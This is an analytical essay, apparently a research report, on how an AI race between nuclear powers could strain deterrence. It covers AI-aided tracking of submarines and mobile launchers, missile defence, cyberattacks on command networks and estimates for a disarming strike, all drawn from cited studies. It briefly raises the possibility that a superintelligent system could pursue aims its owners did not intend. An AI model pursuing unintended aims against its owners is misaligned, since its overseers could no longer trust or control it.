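China was not conquered, and the Soviet threats of 1969 got Moscow talks but no territory. China also gained influence while it was weak. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and President Nixon visited the next year because he wanted its help against Moscow. A weak state can do quite well if two stronger ones are competing for its support.

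From the late 1970s Deng put economic growth ahead of the armed forces. By official figures, military spending fell from about 5 per cent of output in 1979 to under 2 per cent a decade later, and China cut about a million soldiers. This is the best example of a nuclear-armed state using a period of relative safety to catch up economically. But its arsenal was only one reason China felt safe. China had also improved relations with the United States, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was too burdened elsewhere to pose the threat it had in 1969.

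### Cunningham on China's search for leverage

China's nuclear arsenal did not stop the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near the island to discourage moves towards independence, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China could not defeat them, and it could not plausibly threaten nuclear war, because it had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and the United States could have answered with a much larger nuclear force.

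Nuclear-armed states that fell behind have usually either threatened to use nuclear weapons anyway, as NATO did when it thought its armies were weaker, or built conventional forces that could win outright. China instead pursued what Fiona Cunningham, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), calls "strategic substitution". She argues that Chinese leaders learned from crises with the United States that their forces were inadequate, so they looked for weapons that could quickly give them credible leverage. They chose offensive cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons, and precise conventional missiles. The Taiwan crisis was one of the events that shaped this policy, according to an interview with her in ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow*.

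These weapons suit a weaker state because American forces depend on networks, satellites and a small number of bases in the region. If China disabled some of the satellites that guide American aircraft and damaged the runways they use, the United States would still be stronger, but it would have to fight at a disadvantage or escalate. This threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because carrying it out would not be suicidal. China can also begin with a small attack and hold back a larger one.

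Cunningham's account supports the distinction between conquest and lesser losses. China's nuclear arsenal made an American invasion almost unthinkable, but it was little help to Chinese leaders in a dispute over an island, where the country's survival was not at stake. To gain influence in that dispute, China needed other weapons, which it could develop only because its economy and technology were advancing. A state that was still falling behind might never have been able to develop them.

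The 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis is an imperfect test of whether a secure arsenal leaves a state without leverage, because China's arsenal was small and might not have survived a first strike. A larger one might have made Washington more cautious, but it would not have made a nuclear threat over Taiwan much more credible or helped China against two US carrier groups. China's later nuclear build-up suggests that its leaders no longer think non-nuclear substitutes are enough.

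### Why these cases may be a poor guide

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Russia's is partly a continuation of the Soviet one. The cases are also similar. In most of them, the stronger rival was the United States, which had commercial and political reasons not to want a war and little interest in ruling Russia or China. A more ambitious rival might have been harder to deter. Each of the weaker states also had other protection, such as its size, a large army or a powerful friend.

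The stronger rival's lead was slow to become a military advantage. In a later article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth argue that converting economic power into military power has become far harder. The delay gave weaker states time to respond. The Soviet Union replaced its exposed submarines, and China had decades to build missiles that were harder to find.

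Above all, none of these states faced a rival whose lead might grow without end. The American economy outgrew the Soviet one by about 1 percentage point a year in the decade before Gorbachev, and at that rate the ratio between them would take about seventy years to double. If the ratio grew by 20 per cent a year, it would double in less than four years and be about 38 times as large after twenty. A state falling behind that fast might not have time to replace an exposed submarine force, and its rival might no longer need its trade or help. The Cold War cases show that nuclear-armed states can survive being several times poorer than a rival for decades, but in every case the rival remained vulnerable to retaliation, or at least could not be sure that it wasn't.

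## The argument applied to an AI race

Political leaders often describe AI as a race whose winner takes everything. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." If the theory of the nuclear revolution is right, the winner would take much less from any rival with a secure nuclear arsenal. Writers who have applied the theory to AI disagree about whether nuclear weapons would permanently limit the winner or only delay the loser's defeat.

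### The limit on what an AI leader can demand

The technologists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that advanced AI could give one state complete control over its rivals' fate. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) argues that AI could not give a state this control while its rivals can still destroy its cities. The paper accepts that AI will make some states much richer and better armed. But North Korea already resists American demands, even though the American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than its own. If AI made the American economy ten times larger while Russia's stood still, it would be about 150 times the size of Russia's, a much smaller gap than the one with North Korea today.

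The earlier example of a crisis as a contest in risk shows why wealth might matter so little. Suppose the AI leader values a concession at 1, the trailing state values it at 10 because its regime is at stake, and each would lose 50 in a nuclear war. The leader will stand firm up to about a 2 per cent chance of war, and the trailing state up to about 17 per cent. Making the leader richer doesn't change these figures unless it also changes how much the leader values the concession or how much it would lose in a war. To match the trailing state's resolve, the leader would have to cut its losses in a war from 50 to 5. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that a state could dominate its rivals if AI took away their ability to retaliate.

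They also doubt that technological superiority brings political control, even over enemies without nuclear weapons. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy cited Vietnam and the Taliban, which the United States failed to defeat despite far better technology. The United States also had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political norms, and to American leaders' belief that the public would not accept an unprovoked attack. The American stockpile was also small for most of that time.

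Vietnam and Afghanistan are good evidence that an AI leader would find it hard to govern a hostile population, but weaker evidence that it could not achieve a smaller aim. The United States was trying to keep friendly governments in power for many years, which required local support. A state that wanted only a disputed island or better terms of trade would need much less local support.

Fear of nuclear war might restrain the country leading the AI race even if it thought it could win such a war. Winter-Levy points out that governments know what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad life would be if a rival won the AI race. Lalwani asked what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Nobody could test the system in a real attack, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of several American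 cities. Most presidents would probably hesitate, but one who trusted AI too much might attack anyway, like the overconfident government in the bargaining model.

### Whether deterrence would survive AGI

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are less sure that the limit would hold. Following OpenAI's charter, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A state with the only AGI could set the equivalent of millions of brilliant engineers to work on missiles, drones and cyberattacks. It would probably win a conventional war against anyone, and it might want to fight before its rivals developed AGI too.

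Fear of retaliation would normally keep the leader in an AI race from demanding tribute or annexing territory. But the leader could do either if its AGI could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could find a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but that it is far from obvious. Nuclear weapons work with technology from the 1940s and 1950s, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network, although the systems that carry launch orders may be easier to attack.

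They expect a threatened state to protect its deterrent in dangerous ways. It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could also build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. As a last resort, it could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it there, which would harm everyone. Missile defences could not stop such a weapon, but the threat might not be believable, because the theory of nuclear winter depends mainly on smoke from burning cities.

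Goldstein and Salib warn that these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. They want military and AI experts to study the problem together before governments resort to such measures. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects a nuclear-armed state to use AI more dangerously the less it trusts its second strike. A trailing state that wrongly doubted the security of its arsenal could therefore endanger both itself and its rival.

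Even if deterrence survives, Goldstein and Salib expect the AGI leader to win proxy wars and other conflicts that do not threaten a rival's existence. They imagine that the United States loses the race. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could no longer police the world. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib think war could become much more common without making all-out nuclear war much more likely. Jervis would doubt that the nuclear risk would rise so little, since any of those wars could escalate by accident.

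### An arsenal that only buys time

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, more pessimistically, that nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, Washington would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and Moscow to strike before Washington did. The author expects AI to automate military research and produce leaps at least as large.

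The author still thinks a sudden disarming strike would usually be too uncertain to attempt. The leading state could instead let its economy and conventional forces grow, take concessions one at a time, and wait for its rival to weaken. A nuclear arsenal would give the trailing state time, but that time would help only if the state had enough AI of its own to keep its forces safe. The author therefore expects a large American lead to affect other nuclear powers in very different ways.

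| Trailing state | Its position | What the author expects |
|---|---|---|
| China | Has its own AI industry | It can probably keep a first strike too uncertain to attempt, and use the time to protect its forces better |
| Russia | Has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI | Its economic influence withers, and it may eventually collapse politically |
| Smaller nuclear powers | Have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries | They are easier to disarm and may become vassal states |

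The forecast for Russia relies on the Soviet collapse, which also had internal causes. The forecast gives no dates, so it is hard to test. If Russia were still secure in forty years, the author could say that its loss of security had only been delayed.

A commenter on the essay suggested another way around deterrence. A state run by AI could spread its AI systems over many sites and restore them from copies after a war, so it might accept the loss of almost everything else. The author replied that a government that cared about its citizens would still be easy to deter. But a government whose economy no longer needed human workers might become more willing to put its citizens at risk. In the crisis example, the leading state's loss from a nuclear war could then fall from 50 towards 5 without any change in the trailing state's arsenal.

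### Whether the lead keeps growing

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals can adapt to it. If the advantage comes faster than rivals can adapt, their forces will be vulnerable for periods. He and Lalwani think that testing, training and bureaucracy would slow the leader down, but they admit that a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion.

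*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the danger with submarines. If AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, then by 2040 the science will have reached the point it would otherwise have reached in about 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines. The last is due to retire roughly fifty years before 2130, and in 2040 it will not yet have gone on its first deployment.

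This is a thought experiment, and after a scientific advance a military would still have to build sensors and place them in the ocean. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. But bureaucracy slows the trailing state too. If both states take five years to put a new technology into service, the leader's advantage arrives five years late but can still grow.

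Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that comparing AI to the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly AI's effects would appear. The destruction of Hiroshima was immediate and visible to everyone. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them widely has often mattered more than inventing them. This suggests that a state could lead in AI research for years without gaining a comparable military lead.

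Rehman sees two other important differences. Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret, whereas private companies lead AI development and sometimes publish their models, which could help a trailing state catch up. Also, unlike a bomb, a superintelligent system might pursue aims that its owners did not intend. A government that could not trust its best AI would have a smaller usable lead than it seemed to. Rehman expects AI to speed up, but not end, the old contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them, with the advantage passing back and forth.

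### Demands below the nuclear threshold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's limit applies to a state's most important interests, so the state leading the AI race has a reason to make smaller demands. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this to slicing a salami. For example, the United States might build up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while using propaganda to convince Chinese leaders that they could not win a war over the island. It could then make another demand.

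In the crisis example, the trailing state would accept a 17 per cent risk of nuclear war to protect something worth 10, but only about 2 per cent to protect something worth 1. It could therefore lose as much to ten small demands as to one large demand that it would have resisted much harder. But if it resisted each small demand up to its limit, the ten crises together would carry about an 18 per cent risk of war, so the leader would not have reduced the risk by dividing its demands. The tactic works only if the trailing state gives way early, and Jervis thought defenders had good reason not to.

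The author admits that nobody can be sure where a rival's threshold lies, because it may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. AI might help by predicting what a rival's leaders will do, or by manipulating them. The author expects this to be difficult if those leaders have good AI advisers of their own, so a state without such advisers would be more exposed.

The leader might also pressure its rival without using military force. It could take over the rival's export markets, restrict its access to advanced technology, or carry out deniable cyberattacks on its factories. The rival could not credibly threaten nuclear retaliation unless the pressure endangered its regime or food supply. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed. However, that record concerns attempts to force concessions, and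 economic pressure can weaken a state even if it concedes nothing.

A trailing state might try to make nuclear threats credible over smaller interests by automating them with AI. In a survey experiment in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, if an automated system would carry it out. Real leaders in a crisis might react differently. The method would also be as useful to an invader as to a state defending itself, and a fault in the system could start a war nobody wanted.

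### Turning borrowed time into security

Winter-Levy and Lalwani believe a trailing state can protect its forces without matching the leader's technology. Decoys, nets over roads and faster missile trucks are cheap, and the attacker has to overcome all of them at once. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) doubts this would remain true if AI made the leader's weapons much cheaper.

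In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If a trailing state spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the leader has to spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader would need only $10 million. That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale estimates that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall in the price of interceptors would make the two sides' costs equal. If missiles became ten times cheaper as well, the trailing state would regain its cost advantage.

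Access to comparable AI could therefore matter more than the number of warheads. A state that could not develop its own might get it from a friendly state, as Russia might from China. Waltz's doubts about the value of allies concerned sharing nuclear forces. Allies could share AI more easily, and a state that supplied AI to an ally might help keep that ally's second-strike forces secure.

The trailing state also has to know when it is in danger. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the result. Rehman thinks no comparable test will reveal when a rival has built superintelligence. Other states would notice a vast network of undersea sensors, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if the leader's AI became much better at analysing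 intelligence it already had. A trailing state could respond too late, or assume the worst and take dangerous precautions against a threat that did not exist.

A state that has fallen behind could try to slow the leader's AI programme through diplomacy or sabotage, but Pimpale argues that this would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. A treaty could limit missile interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale expects the leader to refuse a treaty that would benefit only its rival. The leader might accept if it feared that a frightened rival would launch by accident, or doubted that its own lead would last.

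## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

A trailing state's nuclear weapons protect it only if some of them would survive an attack and reach their targets. To prevent retaliation, a leading state would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos before their crews could fire, delay the order to retaliate, and intercept any missiles the trailing state still launched. AI could help with each of these tasks, but how much depends on physics, money, and the trailing state's countermeasures, which often require only simple equipment.

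### Finding submarines

AI might make submarines easier to find by combining many weak signals. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described a system that would merge data from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol continuously and share their data with the satellites.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, estimates how long a more conventional search would take. He imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of sea near Russia or China. His assumptions favour the Americans, who know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, detect anything within 10 kilometres without error, and face no interference.

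Two hunters moving at 10 kilometres an hour sweep 400 square kilometres an hour between them, so they need 63 days to cover one region. By then they would certainly have found a submarine that stayed still, but a moving one may slip into water they have already searched. The chance of finding a moving submarine after t days is therefore roughly 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five by then is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent.

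If AI let the hunters detect a submarine at 100 kilometres instead of 10, the 180 days would shrink to 18. Even with that extraordinary advance, the hunters would still have to follow the first submarine they found until they had found the last. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. American crews could make up for this in the Cold War because their boats were much quieter than Soviet ones and could manoeuvre quickly without giving themselves away. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

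False alarms limit any search, however good the software. A more sensitive detector picks up more submarines but also more ships, whales and waves. Suppose satellites check 10 million square kilometres of ocean every hour, one square kilometre at a time, and wrongly report a submarine in one square out of 100,000. They would produce 100 false reports an hour in an area that might hold ten submarines. AI could reduce the error rate by recognising patterns that people miss, but it could not recover a signal too faint to distinguish from noise. Stefanick points out that too many false alarms can make tracking software fail even with unlimited computing power.

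Satellites also have trouble detecting submarines. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, may pick up the wake of a fast submarine near the surface. The chance of this falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can reach some way below the surface but cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait.

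Drones could follow a submarine more closely, but most would run out of power long before its patrol ended. They would have to work in relays, and because nobody could predict where each handover would happen, drones would be needed everywhere. Stefanick calculates that drones able to signal one another over 10 kilometres would have to be no further apart than that, so covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them. AI could make drones cheaper and more independent without changing this spacing. Doubling the signalling range would reduce the number to 25,000, but the drones would have to be louder, and the submarine might already hear them at 10 kilometres.

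A defending navy can protect its missile submarines in several ways that don't require advanced AI. It can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, lay mines, or lead a suspected follower past sensors on the seabed. A Russian design bureau also advertises a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where their aircraft and ships can search for intruders. If the defenders would find an intruder at twice the rate that it would find a missile submarine, they have a two-thirds chance of finding it first.

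Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next twenty years and beyond. American submarines are the safest because their patrol areas are about ten times as large as the Russian or Chinese ones. However, he expects undersea technology to improve in parallel in the United States, China and Russia, which would not happen if one of them gained a large enough lead in AI. His forecast is therefore less convincing if a rival is several years ahead, although the physical limits he finds on detection by sound, light and radar would still apply.

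### Finding mobile launchers

AI has a clearer use on land. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training an image-recognition system are easy to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined several kinds of intelligence in near real time. It also cautions that there is still very little evidence about how armed forces will use AI in the nuclear field.

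Faster analysis gives a launcher less time to drive away after the last sighting, so an attacker has a smaller area to bombard. Radar satellites also remove some of the protection that darkness and cloud used to give crews.

MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* considers what an attacker could achieve by combining radar satellites with other sensors. It finds that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in service, could protect them into the near future. That is a much shorter forecast than Stefanick's twenty years. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, likewise concludes that cheap or readily available countermeasures would defeat tracking by radar satellites.

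Lalwani listed some of MacDonald's countermeasures on 80,000 Hours. Besides using nets and decoys, a state in a crisis could destroy or disable some satellites and move its launchers during the resulting gap in the attacker's coverage, though this would be very provocative. If a state hides 50 launchers among 450 convincing decoys, an attacker that fires two warheads at every vehicle needs 1,000 warheads instead of 100. The decoys are less useful if AI can pick out the real launchers by their heat, weight or radio traffic, and a decoy that imitates all of these is no longer cheap.

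Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset the gains in surveillance, and suggests that some of the tracking problems may be impossible to compute, even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. But an attacker with enough computing power can still lack the information it needs. If twenty launchers enter a tunnel and later come out, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match those that went in with those that came out. If the launchers look alike to every sensor, no computer can work out which match is right.

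A state that doubts it can hide its missiles can also build more of them. For this reason, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that better tracking would lead to arms races. It found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on tracking mobile missiles.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

An attacker with a good enough missile defence would not need to find all of its rival's weapons. The defence would have to detect launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, and hit them, all within the roughly thirty minutes that a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. AI could predict the missiles' paths more quickly and help distinguish real warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

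The current American missile defence system is far too small to stop a nuclear rival's retaliation. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each incoming warhead would give about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be only about 63 per cent. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a larger system that could perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

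Decoys are the hardest problem for missile defense. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space because there is no air to slow the balloon. AI can learn to tell them apart only from examples, and a rival has good reason to hide its decoys. It could also alter its missile tests so that observers collect misleading data.

Winter-Levy, citing work by the physicist Laura Grego, thinks the side launching missiles keeps large advantages over missile defences. It can fire many missiles at once, attack from an unexpected direction, or destroy parts of the defence first. Most of these methods need no AI. A state can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles, though experts disagree about how close it is to being ready. Winter-Levy also suggests a state could smuggle a small nuclear device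 into its rival's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

However, many of these methods only help a state that still has enough weapons to use them. A salvo of 200 missiles would overwhelm a defence that could stop the six that survive a successful first strike. Missile defence therefore matters most in combination with the other routes.

### Blocking the order to retaliate

The American command and control system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites that detect launches, ground radars, command centres and communications links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts and target the warning satellites. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground, because an attacker that knows exactly where they are still could not be sure of destroying them with a direct nuclear hit.

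AI's effect on cyberattacks is much harder to judge. An attacker with better AI might find flaws in a rival's networks, disable its early warning or interrupt its orders. The attacker would probably have to enter those networks in advance and stay there, at the risk that the rival would discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a first strike. The rival will also use several separate networks with different software, and some of its equipment may not be digital. Winter-Levy adds that only delaying the rival's orders might still help by giving the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers.

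States have long prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. In most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it ever entered full service. Neither method requires advanced AI, but both reduce leaders' control over whether their country uses nuclear weapons.

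### Why the attacker has to succeed everywhere

An attacker that destroyed every Chinese submarine would still face the missiles on Chinese trucks. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of achieving each of four things: destroying all the submarines, destroying all the mobile launchers, destroying all the silos before they fire, and blocking launch orders long enough to finish the job. If the four are independent, the chance of achieving all of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In the bargaining model, an attack was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 90 per cent, or 99 per cent if retaliation was ten times as damaging. To reach 90 per cent overall, the attacker would need a chance of about 97.4 per cent on each task.

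The four are probably not independent. A breakthrough in AI might improve all of them, and if they always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 90 per cent instead of 66. But an attacker that relied on one AI system to interpret all its intelligence could miss submarines, launchers and command posts because of the same fault or deception. A mistake in timing could also spread, because if one submarine reported an attack a few minutes too early, launcher crews could scatter and silo crews could fire.

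An attacker cannot rehearse a whole disarming strike. Its navy can practise following one enemy submarine, and its air force can test interceptors against decoys of its own design. But it cannot sink a rival's submarines to check its method, and testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. It could practise on a copy of the network, but the copy would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the network's design, which the rival guards closely.

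The lack of testing makes overconfidence more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. Experience usually corrects both errors, but a government considering a disarming strike would have no experience of one and would have to train its AI partly on simulated data.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

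Pimpale accepts that an attacker has to do all of this at once. He argues that the obstacle has been cost rather than physics, and that a state with a large AI lead could afford several enormous military projects at the same time. His longer essay sets the strike between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace and by then can do almost all routine office work and most programming, though it does not have to be superintelligent. In his scenario, either the United States or China is well ahead of the other, and only those two could attempt a strike.

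He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest. Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can hit them without advanced tracking, and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to locate only the few submarines at sea and strike everything else before the victim's leaders could respond.

| Part of the plan | Pimpale's estimate | What the estimate depends on |
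|---|---|---|
| Price of military hardware | About ten times lower by the mid-2030s | AI reducing production costs as well as design costs |
| Speed of the attack | Under 10 minutes from nearby submarines or orbit, when leaders need at least 15 to respond | Surprise, and no earlier decision to let others order a launch |
| Missile defence | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space | The rival being unable to add missiles and decoys more cheaply |
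| Deaths in the target country | Tens of thousands instead of millions | Very accurate missiles with very small warheads |
| Time from gaining the AI lead to being able to strike | 2 to 5 years | The rival failing to protect itself during those years |

Pimpale's evidence on prices is suggestive but incomplete. At the two American launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, sales and administration 21 or 22 per cent, and production and operations the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production and operations free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. For costs to fall to a tenth, production and operations would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of engineering work, and that suppliers'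 prices include their own research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The case that an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival is weakest on submarines. Pimpale relies on radar and lidar satellites to find them, and he concedes that only underwater drones could then follow them consistently. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track submarines that stay slow and deep. A fleet of 100,000 drones would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, or $100 billion at $1 million each, which a superpower might be able to afford. But whatever their price, the drones would have to signal loudly enough to reach one another, and the submarine might hear them.

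Surprise would also be difficult, because nobody could place 100,000 interceptors in orbit secretly, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some orbital weapons as, say, a data centre. A rival that saw the interceptors going up could send more submarines to sea and keep some launchers moving, so the attacker could no longer strike its forces in their more vulnerable peacetime posture. Pimpale agrees that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he expects the attacker's AI to develop countermeasures faster than the defender can develop new defences.

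Pimpale assesses what is technically possible, not whether a government would attempt it. A surprise attack in peacetime would require leaders to risk their cities when nobody was threatening them. He argues that a lower death toll would make such an attack easier to contemplate. The leading state might instead prefer to display its forces and demand that its rival give in. This threat would save lives if it worked, but it would also give the rival time and a strong reason to respond.

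His argument does show that a state can become vulnerable through its own routines. A government that keeps nearly all its weapons in known places, trusting that a crisis would give it time to disperse them, has a less secure second strike than one would expect from the number of its submarines and trucks. It can fix this without AI if it is willing to pay for more patrols.

### Fast takeoff and windows of vulnerability

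The countermeasures described so far all take time to put in place, and a trailing state might not have that time in a fast takeoff lasting weeks or months. The usual explanation for such a takeoff is that AI systems would do the research needed to build better ones. Suppose the first improved system takes twelve months to develop, and each system halves the time needed for the next. The second would take six months and the third would take three, and all later systems, however many there were, would arrive within two years of the start.

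Military equipment could not improve at that rate. Pimpale points out that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Suppose a new undersea sensor takes eight years to research and design and two years to build and test at sea. If AI reduced the first eight years to nothing, building and testing it would still take two years, and the navy would then have to make and deploy thousands of them.

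A fast takeoff would threaten some parts of an arsenal sooner than others. Better image analysis and cyberattacks need mostly software, since the satellites and target networks already exist, while interceptors and undersea drones need factories, launches and ships. A state that relies on truck-mounted missiles and has poorly protected networks could become vulnerable within months, while one with submarines at sea would probably have years.

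A rival is also least likely to notice the advances in software. If the leading state's AI learned to find the trailing state's launchers in existing satellite images, the trailing state would keep hiding them in ways that no longer worked. It might even test its camouflage against its own, weaker AI and wrongly conclude that the launchers were still hidden.

Winter-Levy calls these periods windows of vulnerability. Even without a fast takeoff, they can open whenever a government is slow to adapt. The leading state may feel pressure to use its advantage before the window closes. The trailing state can reduce the danger by changing its routines unpredictably, relying on several kinds of forces, and assuming that its rival can interpret all the sensor data it collects. Lalwani recommends that governments also bring AI experts into nuclear planning and check their nuclear systems for flaws that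 advanced AI could exploit, however fast they expect AI to progress.

### What AI could do in 2026

The most relevant recent evidence concerns computer security. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as proof that AI can find software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker could use this ability to delay an early-warning system or make its operators doubt its output, but probably could not take full control of it.

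Finding flaws in software that a researcher can examine is very different from disabling a nuclear command network. The attacker may have no copy of the network's software and no connection to the network. The attacker would have to get in, stay unnoticed for months or years, and then block several separate channels at exactly the right moment. Mythos gives governments good reason to worry about the ordinary computers around a nuclear force, such as those of suppliers and maintenance contractors, but it does not show that an attacker could stop an order to retaliate. No one knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, who can use it to find and repair the same flaws.

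In his longer essay, Pimpale cites measurements of general ability by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as showing that 2026 models could complete tasks of about an hour with 80 per cent reliability. That length has been growing exponentially, and if it doubled every four months, it would exceed a forty-hour working week in less than two years. This is strong evidence that AI will soon do more of the design work behind new weapons. But it is weak evidence about physical engineering, which Pimpale describes as a weakness of current models, and no evidence about whether a satellite can find a submarine.

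How long a lead lasts matters as much as what the best model can do. Pimpale estimated in the same essay that the United States was about seven months ahead of China and thought the order could easily reverse. If the leading state needs two to five years to turn its AI into a disarming force, a rival seven months behind would have comparable AI for most of that period and could use it to protect its weapons. Pimpale also thought the gap might widen, because governments could stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories and better AI could speed up the leader's research.

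The estimate covers the lead in AI models, not in military use, so a state with slightly weaker AI but faster procurement could still be the first to change its forces. Unlike China, Russia has no significant AI industry. Pimpale expects it to rely on freely available models several years behind the best, which could leave it without comparable AI for the whole two to five years. It would then have to depend on decoys, protected home waters and the size of its arsenal, or get better AI from China.

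## What each view predicts for an AI race, and what states are doing

Revolution theorists expect a state with secure nuclear forces to tolerate a rival's lead in AI. Their critics expect it to keep competing, either because its forces may not stay secure or because competition brings other benefits. Fearon applied the revolution argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The critics wrote mainly about the Cold War, so the last two columns of this table extend their reasoning to AI.

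| Area | Revolution theorists | Critics who think stalemate can be undone | Critics who think competition pays anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear build-ups | Enough protected warheads to retaliate, and little more | Large and continuing, especially by a state that fears for its forces | Selective, to reassure allies or make the rival spend more |
| Missile defence | Little effort, because rivals can defeat it cheaply | Serious effort, because it could stop a weakened retaliation | Worth building if the rival must spend more to counter it |
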